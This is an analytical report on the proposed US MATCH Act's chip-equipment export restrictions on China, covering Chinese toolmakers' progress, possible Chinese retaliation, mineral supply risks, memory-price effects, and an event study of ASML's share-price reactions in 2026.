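Forecasts of when China will catch up differ mainly in what they measure. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) notes that, a month before the news about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had forecast commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography for the mid-2030s. A few machines do not refute a forecast about commercial scale, though 20 in 2027 would make the forecast date look too late. The headline of an article by James (2026), *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 for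 a viable domestic scanner capable of 7-nanometre chips. That is a harder target than the 28-nanometre chips Aishengna's scanner is meant to make.

EUV tools are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype scanner that was years from production. 上观新闻's *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年* reports that a company called 朗道燧岩 exhibited a prototype of the light source alone in October 2026, and that its staff said volume production was three to five years away.

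### Do bans speed up rivals?

Dassen of ASML argues that they do, and fabs with no foreign supplier would plausibly try local machines. Their current reluctance to do so hurts Naura's profits. Its gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4%, partly because it paid to improve new products during customers' trials and partly because it gave discounts to bulk buyers. If Chinese fabs could no longer buy foreign tools, Naura could drop the discounts and spend the money on research.

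The Chinese toolmaker SMEE was founded in 2002, and Beijing was already pushing fabs to switch to domestic equipment before the MATCH Act was introduced. According to CSIS, China introduced a rule in December 2025, four months before the bill, that fabs should buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* adds that the current five-year plan aims for 80% self-sufficiency in chips by 2030 and prioritises a fully domestic set of tools for 7-nanometre production.

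The Next Web says the half-domestic rule threatens $18 billion of annual American equipment sales. That estimate looks much too high, because Applied, Lam and KLA earn only about $18–19 billion a year from all of China, and the rule would leave up to half of the market open to foreigners.

Bernstein's May forecast is a better guide to the sales foreign toolmakers would lose to Chinese rivals without the bill. It projects that foreign toolmakers will sell about $44 billion of equipment in China in 2028. They would sell $57 billion if their share stayed at its 2026 level of 74%. Only losses beyond that $13 billion difference can be attributed to the bill.

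The history of earlier controls offers some support for both sides. Corporate records date Aishengna to August 2023, ten months after the first big American rules and a few weeks before the Dutch licence requirement took effect, which suggests a link to the controls. But foreign governments have withheld EUV machines from China more completely than any other tool, and after about seven years China had a prototype. Chinese etching tools advanced much faster, even though Tokyo Electron could still sell its own to Chinese fabs. A machine's technical difficulty seems to matter more than the strictness of the ban.

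ChinaTalk finds the argument about speeding up rivals weak overall, but accepts that a ban could push Chinese fabs towards local etching and deposition tools. That seems about right. A ban would probably do more to get existing Chinese tools adopted than to help invent new ones, so it would help Naura and AMEC, whose machines already work, sooner than Aishengna. Their immediate gain would still be limited, because neither can keep up with its existing orders. Aishengna would gain later, once its scanner was good enough for a desperate fab to accept, though still worse than ASML's. If the 2027 plan holds, that could happen within the five years that the House bill's restrictions would last.

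The effect would extend to sales that stay legal. Chinese fabs outside the bill's list could still buy from Applied, but they would run the risk that Congress might add them later. On the narrow reading of the House substitute used earlier, Applied sells about $4.6 billion of machines a year to such fabs. If a fifth of those orders moved to Chinese suppliers, Applied would lose $0.9 billion on top of the $1.5 billion it would lose directly. On the broad reading, the extra loss would be only about $0.4 billion, because the bill itself would already have removed most of the sales.

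Chinese customers might not return to foreign toolmakers after the restrictions end. Once a fab has spent a year qualifying an AMEC machine and tuned its process around it, going back to Lam means another round of trials. The five-year expiry in the House bill is therefore worth less to foreign toolmakers than it appears. AMEC's machines are already running abroad, so Lam and Tokyo Electron may also face stronger competition outside China.

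### The Chinese toolmakers' own suppliers

Every version of the MATCH Act treats Chinese toolmakers' sites as covered facilities, whatever they produce, so foreign suppliers could not send them controlled parts.

The harm this would do is hard to estimate. SMEE says more than 90% of its parts are local, a figure repeated in DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), but one missing part can hold up a whole machine. If a scanner needs 1,000 kinds of key part, up to 100 would still come from abroad, and companies usually replace the easiest ones first. In *国产芯组团亮相工博会* (金 and 胡, 2026), AMEC vice-president Liu Zhiqiang said the company had relied heavily on local suppliers to develop its latest etching machine, which implies that it had not relied on them for everything. Naura did not identify the supplies it was short of, so it is unclear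 whether they were foreign.

Chinese immersion lithography is also vulnerable in its supply of resist, a chemical that even a perfect scanner needs to print anything. According to James, Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use. Most of it comes from Japan. American rules are harder to apply to resist than to machines because resist contains no chips, but Japan could restrict its export.

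The MATCH Act could speed up Chinese toolmakers by guaranteeing them customers, but its ban on parts would make their machines harder to build. In the short run, the parts ban could have the stronger effect on lithography. The guaranteed customers would probably matter more for etching, where Chinese suppliers are further along. In both cases, foreign makers of pumps, valves and power supplies would lose customers.

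### Measures already in force

Beijing has not yet retaliated against the MATCH Act, but it has put several legal tools in place and used some of them in other disputes.

| Date | Measure | Occasion and status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended for one year in November 2025, though exporters still need licences |
| April 2025 | Export restrictions on seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium | Reportedly suspended in part in November 2025 |
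| December 2025 | Export controls on silver | Announced |
| April 2026 | Supply-chain security regulations | In force |
| April 2026 | Regulations against foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction | Issued |
| August 2026 | Tighter controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, and six American entities put on a countermeasure list | Reply to two US agencies |

The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end in November 2026 unless Beijing renewed it.

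The State Council, China's cabinet, published the *Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* on 7 April 2026, five days after Baumgartner introduced the bill. Officials must have drafted the regulations earlier, so they cannot be a response to the bill. According to The Next Web, the regulations bring more than 15 agencies into one system and authorise legal action against companies that the authorities consider harmful to China's supply chains. CSIS notes that they took effect immediately and combine existing powers, such as export controls and anti-sanctions rules, in one framework.

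*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's People's Daily Online, gives the same date for the regulations on extraterritorial jurisdiction. The regulations allow China to take countermeasures when another country applies its laws abroad in ways that break international law and harm Chinese interests.

Together these rules could leave a toolmaker unable to comply with both American and Chinese law. If BIS refused ASML a licence to repair SMIC's scanners, continuing the repairs would break American law, but Chinese officials could treat stopping them as harm to the supply chain. The authorities could then act against ASML's offices, staff and spare parts in China. It would also matter which country wrote the controls, because the second set of regulations covers an American rule applied to a Dutch machine, whereas a Dutch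 rule with the same content is an ordinary export control. The supply-chain regulations could apply in either case.

China's commerce ministry says companies have nothing to fear from the new laws. On 1 December, after Washington warned businesses about them, a spokesperson called the laws defensive and said they did not target any country, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

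### Threats and guesses

China's statements on the bill have been angry but unspecific. After the House committee approved it in April, the commerce ministry warned that the legislation would "severely disrupt the international economic and trade order" and promised to take "necessary measures", without naming any. In July, when senators moved to add the bill to the defence package, Chow reported embassy spokesman Liu Chang as saying that arbitrary damage to supply chains served no one's interest. The foreign ministry issued a sharper statement about "economic coercion" in November, but it concerned a separate American rule on remote access to chips.

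Beijing's August measures responded to steps that American agencies had already taken, and they hit American companies. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling the measures restrained and threatening more if Washington added new restrictions. The case of Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of ordinary chips with a Chinese owner, is less reassuring for ASML. According to CSIS, the Dutch government took control of the company in 2025, partly under American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting parts shortage shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

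Analysts disagree about how Beijing would respond to the MATCH Act. Benson and Linafelter of CSIS think a sweeping law would almost certainly make Beijing use its new powers more, with European companies among the victims. ChinaTalk argues that a measure Congress forced on the president might provoke Beijing less than one he chose himself, because Beijing would gain nothing by pressing him to withdraw it. It cites the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, with which Congress restricted Soviet trade against the White House's wishes and, in ChinaTalk's view, caused little backlash. But it concedes that China might not care who wrote the law and might restrict rare earths anyway.

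Chinese fabs' dependence on foreign tools has so far given Beijing a reason not to retaliate against the companies that make them. Cutting off magnets to ASML would have delayed scanners bound for Shanghai as well as Taiwan. If the MATCH Act barred ASML from selling immersion scanners to Chinese-owned fabs, that reason would largely disappear in ASML's case, just when Beijing had the most cause to retaliate. Retaliating against Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron would still do China more harm, since many of its fabs could still buy from them.

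### Which toolmakers need which minerals

Toolmakers disclose little about the minerals they buy from China, often through several layers of suppliers. But the way their machines work gives a fair idea of where the companies are exposed.

| Mineral | Use in chipmaking tools | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium, terbium | Magnets that keep their strength when hot, for the motors that move wafers and masks | ASML, Nikon, Canon, KLA |
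| Yttrium | Coatings that protect etching chambers from corrosive gases, and crystals for some lasers | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied; KLA for lasers |
| Gallium | Some power and radio-frequency electronics | Makers of etching and deposition tools, through suppliers |
| Germanium | Infrared lenses and sensors | Small amounts in many tools |

ASML and the Japanese scanner makers depend most on magnets, because a scanner's stage needs powerful, stable motors to accelerate a wafer rapidly and then place it to within nanometres. For Lam and Tokyo Electron, yttrium is more likely to be the problem. They also need it for servicing, because yttrium coatings wear away and customers worldwide need replacement parts.

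Toolmakers use small quantities of magnets compared with car makers, so they could store many months' supply at little cost. But a shortage would affect all their customers, while the MATCH Act removes only Chinese ones. If a shortage delayed a tenth of ASML's expected 2026 sales, the revenue affected would be about €4.5 billion, more than half of what the original bill would cost the company in a year. Most of that revenue would be delayed rather than permanently lost.

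### Memory chips for everyone else

CSIS raises a cost of the MATCH Act that would fall mostly on buyers of memory chips. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and if they lost new scanners and servicing, they would make less memory during a severe shortage. Benson and Linafelter put the rise in memory prices at about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and expect data centres to take 70% of the year's supply. They say the shortage could last into the 2030s.

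The shortage is real, and it was the main reason Lin and colleagues raised their forecast of Chinese equipment spending in May. Whether the bill would noticeably worsen it depends on how far Chinese output fell. With the middle set of failure rates used earlier, losing parts and service would cut Chinese companies' output by 28% in the first year. If they make 10% of the world's supply of some type of memory, that would remove 2.8% of world supply. If buyers reduce their purchases by only 3% when prices rise 10%, prices would go up by about 9%. That would hurt buyers, but it is a tenth of the increase that CSIS reports for a single quarter.

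The loss of growth could be larger if CXMT and YMTC could not equip their six planned fabs. Foreign rivals would need years to build replacement fabs, so the shortfall would be largest around 2028. Stockpiled scanners and generous licences for servicing and parts would reduce it.

CSIS's warning that the bill could hold back American AI is less convincing than its warning about consumer electronics. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a kind of stacked DRAM, and The Next Web reported that CXMT was unlikely to start mass production of its version in 2026, so American data centres cannot be relying on CXMT's. They would feel the effect indirectly, because Chinese phone and computer makers that could not get enough memory from CXMT would bid for Samsung's and Micron's, raising the price of ordinary memory for everyone. The exception for existing foreign-owned fabs should spare Samsung's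 and SK Hynix's plants in China the worst effects.

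## How share prices responded

ASML's shares fell 3.1% in New York on 2 April 2026, the day Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so the fall gives some idea of how much they thought the bill would cost ASML. But shares also move for other reasons, which that month included a war, a boom in AI chips and ASML's own quarterly results.

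### Subtracting the sector

Economists handle this problem with an event study. They estimate how far a share would have moved that day without the news, and subtract that from how far it did move:

abnormal return = actual return − (sensitivity × sector return)

A share's sensitivity, usually called beta, is how much the share normally moves when its sector moves by 1%. The iShares Semiconductor ETF, a fund that holds the American-listed shares of chip companies, is a convenient stand-in for the sector. Stoculator's *iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX) NASDAQ* (2026) lists the fund's daily prices, and its *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML) NASDAQ* (2026) lists those of ASML's shares in New York. Over the 42 trading days from 2 February to 1 April, ASML moved by about 1.01% for each 1% move in the fund.

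For 2 April the calculation runs as follows:

- ASML went from $1,359.76 to $1,317.23, a fall of 3.1%.
- The fund went from $338.54 to $339.61, a rise of 0.3%.
- With a sensitivity of 1.01, ASML should also have risen by 0.3%.
- Its abnormal return was therefore about −3.4%.

That shortfall is well outside the normal range. Over the preceding 42 days, the standard deviation of the daily gap between ASML and the fund was about 1.1 percentage points, and ASML never trailed the fund by more than 1.9 points in a day. The choice of benchmark makes little difference. FRED's *PHLX Semiconductor Equal Weighted Net Total Return Index (NASDAQESOXNR)* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, shows that an equally weighted index of chip companies rose 0.8% that day, which would make ASML's shortfall slightly larger.

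The timing also suggests that the bill affected ASML's share price. ASML and the fund both opened 4.0% down, hours before the news. *Lam Research slides as semicap sell-off accelerates on Middle East shock fears* (2026) attributes that day's selling to the war and a possible energy shock. Lam was down about 5.7% at one point. The fund then recovered and closed near its high for the day. ASML also recovered, to within 0.3% of the previous day's close, but ended the day 2.9% below that peak. Bloomberg Government's report is time-stamped 2:59 p.m. in New York, an hour before the close. Daily prices do not show when ASML peaked, so the timing is not conclusive.

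### The Easter gap

The Amsterdam exchange had already closed when the news came out, and it stayed shut on Good Friday and Easter Monday. New York closed only on Good Friday, so it traded for all of Monday before European investors had their first chance to react on Tuesday 7 April.

Reports of ASML's fall in Amsterdam that Tuesday differ because the price kept moving. CNBC reported the shares down about 2.6% shortly after noon local time. Less than an hour later they were down 4.1% at €1,114, after falling as much as 4.7%, according to Sterling and Vifflin of Reuters. In Frankfurt, where ASML's shares also trade, they closed at €1,113.80, down 3.9% from €1,159.40 before the holiday, according to Stoculator's *ASML Holding N.V. (ASME.DE) XETRA* (2026).

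Adding this to the New York fall would be wrong, because European investors were mostly catching up with the same news. New York prices alone give a cleaner total. From the close on 1 April to the close on 7 April, ASML lost 3.9% while the fund gained 2.7%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. A longer window gives investors time to digest a complicated bill, but prices over that window also reflect more unrelated news.

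On 8 April ASML rose 8.8% in New York, although the bill had not changed. Benzinga's *What's Going On With Applied Materials Stock Wednesday?* (2026) attributes that day's rally in chip shares to President Trump's announcement of a two-week halt in attacks on Iran. ASML beat the fund by 2.3 points, recovering about a third of its earlier underperformance.

### Results, a softer draft and a committee vote

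The table shows how ASML's New York-listed shares moved on the main dates in April. The last column is the simple difference in percentage points, since the sensitivity is close to one.

| April 2026 | Event | ASML | Chip fund | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bill introduced | −3.1% | +0.3% | −3.4 |
| 6 | New York open, Europe closed | −1.0% | +1.3% | −2.3 |
| 7 | Europe reopens | +0.2% | +1.1% | −0.9 |
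| 8 | US pauses attacks on Iran | +8.8% | +6.5% | +2.3 |
| 15 | ASML's first-quarter results | −2.4% | +0.2% | −2.6 |
| 16 | Softened draft of the bill | −4.8% | +1.0% | −5.8 |
| 17 | Day after the draft | +3.5% | +2.4% | +1.1 |
| 21 | Report of a letter urging curbs on ASML | −1.2% | +0.8% | −1.9 |
| 22 | House committee approves the bill | −1.0% | +2.6% | −3.7 |

ASML's biggest shortfall came, surprisingly, on the day the sponsors softened the bill. The company's results from the day before may explain this. ASML (2026) had raised its forecast for 2026 sales to €36–40 billion, but its outlook for the second quarter disappointed some traders, according to *ASML drops as export-control uncertainty and softer Q2 outlook weigh post-earnings* (2026). In Frankfurt, most of the fall came on the 15th, when the shares lost 4.3%, and they lost only another 0.7% on the 16th. Part of New York's fall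 on the 16th therefore reversed a late rally there the previous afternoon, after European trading had ended.

The draft may also have contributed. It dropped the named ban on cryogenic etching tools but kept the one on immersion scanners. Reuters, as relayed by TrendForce, also reported that the committee would vote the following Wednesday. A milder bill can be worse for shareholders if it is more likely to pass. For example, if investors had seen a 10% chance of a law that would cut ASML's value by 24%, and now saw a 20% chance of one that would cut it by 20%, their expected loss would rise from 2.4% to 4%.

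On the day of the vote, ASML fell as much as 5.5% in New York before recovering most of the loss. It had closed up 0.9% in Frankfurt, so the selling came after European hours. Investors had known the date of the vote for almost a week, but they may not have known how lopsided it would be. They also had other bad news about China. The day before the vote, Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that John Moolenaar was urging the State Department to curb ASML's sales. His letter said that the company planned to start shipping some DUV scanners to China as early as the autumn.

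By 22 April ASML had gained 6% since the day before the bill appeared, and the fund had gained 28%. The bill cannot account for all of that difference, because Applied Materials had gained only 14%. The fund consists mostly of chipmakers, whose shares were rising faster than toolmakers' that month. Applied, another toolmaker, is a closer comparison for ASML over several weeks. On 14 April, the day before ASML's results, both companies' shares were up 12% since the start of the month. Either the bill's effect on ASML had worn off by then or it was lowering both companies' share prices.

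### The other toolmakers

Applied fell 1.5% on 2 April, according to Stoculator's *Applied Materials, Inc. (AMAT) NASDAQ* (2026), and trailed the fund by 1.8 percentage points. That gap is too small to attribute to the bill, since Applied's daily return had differed from the fund's by more on four of the five trading days from 20 to 26 March. KLA fell 0.2%, from $1,519.84 to $1,516.77, according to Twelve Data's *KLA Corporation*. Investors seem to have expected the bill to hurt mainly ASML, although Applied could lose about as large a share of its sales if the bill is interpreted broadly.

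The softened draft and the vote also did little to lift Applied's shares. They fell 1.1% on 16 April, when the fund rose 1.0%, and rose 2.3% on 22 April, almost as much as the fund.

Later in the year the American toolmakers had much worse days than any of these, on dates when the bill took no known step in Congress. On 28 April Applied closed down 5.9%, and AlphaStreet (2026) reported Lam down 4.9% during that session, in what it called a broad sell-off across the equipment sector. Axios' *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled* (2026) reports that on 1 July KLA fell 12%, Applied 10% and Lam 9.7%, while the main Philadelphia chip index fell 6.3%. Chip shares had just finished a record quarter. KLA fell 5.7 points more than the index, a gap almost as large as ASML's largest shortfall in the table above.

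Nikon's shares fell 13% in eight weeks, from ¥1,961 at the close on 3 March (Stock Alarm, 2026) to ¥1,705.50 on 28 April (Stock Analysis, *Nikon Corporation (TYO:7731)*, 2026), while most chip shares rose. The bill is an unlikely cause, because Nikon had no recent immersion sales to lose and was about to report a heavy annual loss. Tariffs and exchange rates also affect its much larger camera business. Subtracting a chip index's return would not help much to isolate the bill's effect, because Nikon's shares move largely independently of the wider market, with a beta of only 0.22 (Stock Analysis, 2026).

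### What the analysts expected

Most analysts who estimated ASML's loss in early April expected it to be modest. Michael Roeg of Degroof Petercam told Reuters that sales might fall by a "single digit" percentage. Sandeep Deshpande, who made JPMorgan's estimate of a fall of up to 10% in earnings per share, assumed that chipmakers outside China would expand to fill the gap and buy many more machines from ASML, though not enough to replace the Chinese sales. Based on the estimates given earlier for the original bill, ASML would have to resell about four-fifths of the scanners meant for China to limit its loss of profit to 10%, which is possible in a severe shortage but optimistic.

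Ben Barringer of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot told CNBC that the older machines affected by the bill made up 10–15% of ASML's sales and that about half of them went to China, so the company would lose around 5% of its sales at first and less later. The 10–15% figure looks much too low, because immersion DUV scanners alone made up about 31% of ASML's total sales in 2025 and the bill would have covered every model. Barringer may have counted only the less advanced ones.

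Citi and Stephane Houri of the broker ODDO BHF commented without giving an estimate. Citi viewed the bill "negatively", while Houri expected a broad ban to bring some orders forward and then hurt results in the medium term. *Barron's* said in a headline, collected by Alpha Spread's *ASML Shares Fall After U.S. Lawmakers Propose Tougher China Export Limits* (2026), that the bill could take "double digits" off ASML's sales. That is closer to the 15–17% estimated earlier for a year with no resales.

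Few brokers seem to have changed their advice. Zakomoldina's *ASML shares fall nearly 5% on risk of new US restrictions* reported 36 recommendations to buy ASML on 7 April, five to hold and three to sell. By 30 November there were 38 to buy and one to sell, according to the Investing.com page *ASML Holding NV (ASML)* (2026), though the two counts may cover different brokers.

Brokers raised their price targets for the American toolmakers. *Lam Research Corp (LRCX)*, also on Investing.com, shows Susquehanna raising its target for Lam from $325 to $350 on 9 April, a week after the bill appeared. On 13 April UBS raised its Lam target from $275 to $310 and Stifel from $280 to $300. Citi raised its target for KLA from $1,800 to $2,064 on 1 May, according to *KLA Corporation (KLAC)*. The brokers may have lowered their forecasts for China because of the bill but raised their forecasts of demand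 elsewhere by more.

### What a 3% fall implies

A simple formula connects a fall in the share price with investors' expectations:

fall in share price ≈ increase in the chance of enactment × share of value lost if enacted

A 3% fall in the share price is equally consistent with a 30% chance of losing 10% of the company's value and a 10% chance of losing 30%. The fall reflects only the product of the chance and the loss, so estimating the chance requires a separate estimate of the loss.

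The table does this for ASML, using the abnormal fall on 2 April and the larger one up to 7 April. The 10% row matches JPMorgan's estimate. The 24% row matches the fall in operating income estimated earlier for the original bill, assuming that no machines are resold and that the fall lasts indefinitely.

| Value lost if the bill became law | Chance implied by a 3.4% fall | Chance implied by a 6.6% fall |
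|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | more than 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 66% |
| 24% | 14% | 28% |
| 30% | 11% | 22% |

Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce. The MATCH Act had sponsors from both parties and a companion bill on the way, so in early April a 14% or even 28% chance of enactment would have been a reasonable estimate, but 66% would have been too high. If the bill caused the whole fall up to 7 April, investors must have feared a bigger loss than JPMorgan did.

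Investors must also have expected the losses to last. ASML was worth about €450 billion before the Easter break. The estimated loss of operating income under the original bill is €4.4 billion a year, or €22 billion over the five years before the House version expires. That is about 5% of the company's value, before tax and without allowing for growth. On that basis, a 3.4% fall would imply that on the day the bill appeared, investors thought it about 70% likely to pass, which is hard to believe. More probably, they doubted that the restrictions would end on time, or that Chinese customers would come back if the restrictions did end.

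Another weakness of the formula is that it measures only the change in investors' expectations. Some investors had probably allowed for tighter controls already, since people who follow the industry closely would have noticed when McGuire urged Congress in November 2025 to suspend the allies' exemptions. In that case, the fall in April understates the total discount for export controls in ASML's price.

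### Less fear, or more demand?

ASML's shares soon rose far above their level before the bill, reaching €1,666.40 in Frankfurt on 19 June, 50% more than on 7 April, according to Google Finance's *ASML Holding NV*. By then the House committee had approved the bill, and Baumgartner had just drafted it as an amendment to the defence bill. On 15 July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks announced that the measure would join the Senate's package. ASML's shares rose 3.2% in Amsterdam the next day, to €1,598.40, according to Google Finance. ASML publishes its second-quarter results in mid-July, so that rise is weak evidence of the bill's effect.

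ASML did not regain the ground it had lost to other chip companies, so its share price gives no sign that investors had stopped worrying about the bill. ConvexTrade's *Semiconductors (SMH) in 2026* (2026), which follows a different chip fund, shows a gain of 68% from the end of March to 15 June, while ASML rose 49% from the end of March to 19 June. ASML also fell behind Applied after being level with it in mid-April. On 20 May ASML closed at €1,333 in Amsterdam, according to Twelve Data's *ASML Holding N.V* (2026), about 12% above its Frankfurt price on 1 April, while Applied had gained 21%. Disappointment with ASML's April results could explain some of this lag.

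Stronger demand is the better explanation for the rally. The midpoint of ASML's forecast for 2026 sales rose by 22% between January and October, more than the roughly 17% that the original bill would have cost it in a full year. An investor could therefore have taken the worst case seriously and still paid more for the shares.

The rally did not last. On 30 November, three days before Tim Scott endorsed the bill, ASML traded at €1,198. That was 31% below its peak of €1,741 and only 3% above its price just before the Easter break, even though the company now expected much higher sales. By then the bill was close to joining the defence package and the Dutch government was protesting, so investors had good reason to think it more likely to pass. A general fall in chip shares would also have lowered ASML's price. Nikon, which has little to lose from the bill, was down too, at ¥1,531 on 26 November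 according to *Nikon Corp. (7731)* (2026). Brokers' price targets for ASML were still well above the market price. They averaged €2,096, and even the lowest, €1,288, was 8% above the 30 November price.
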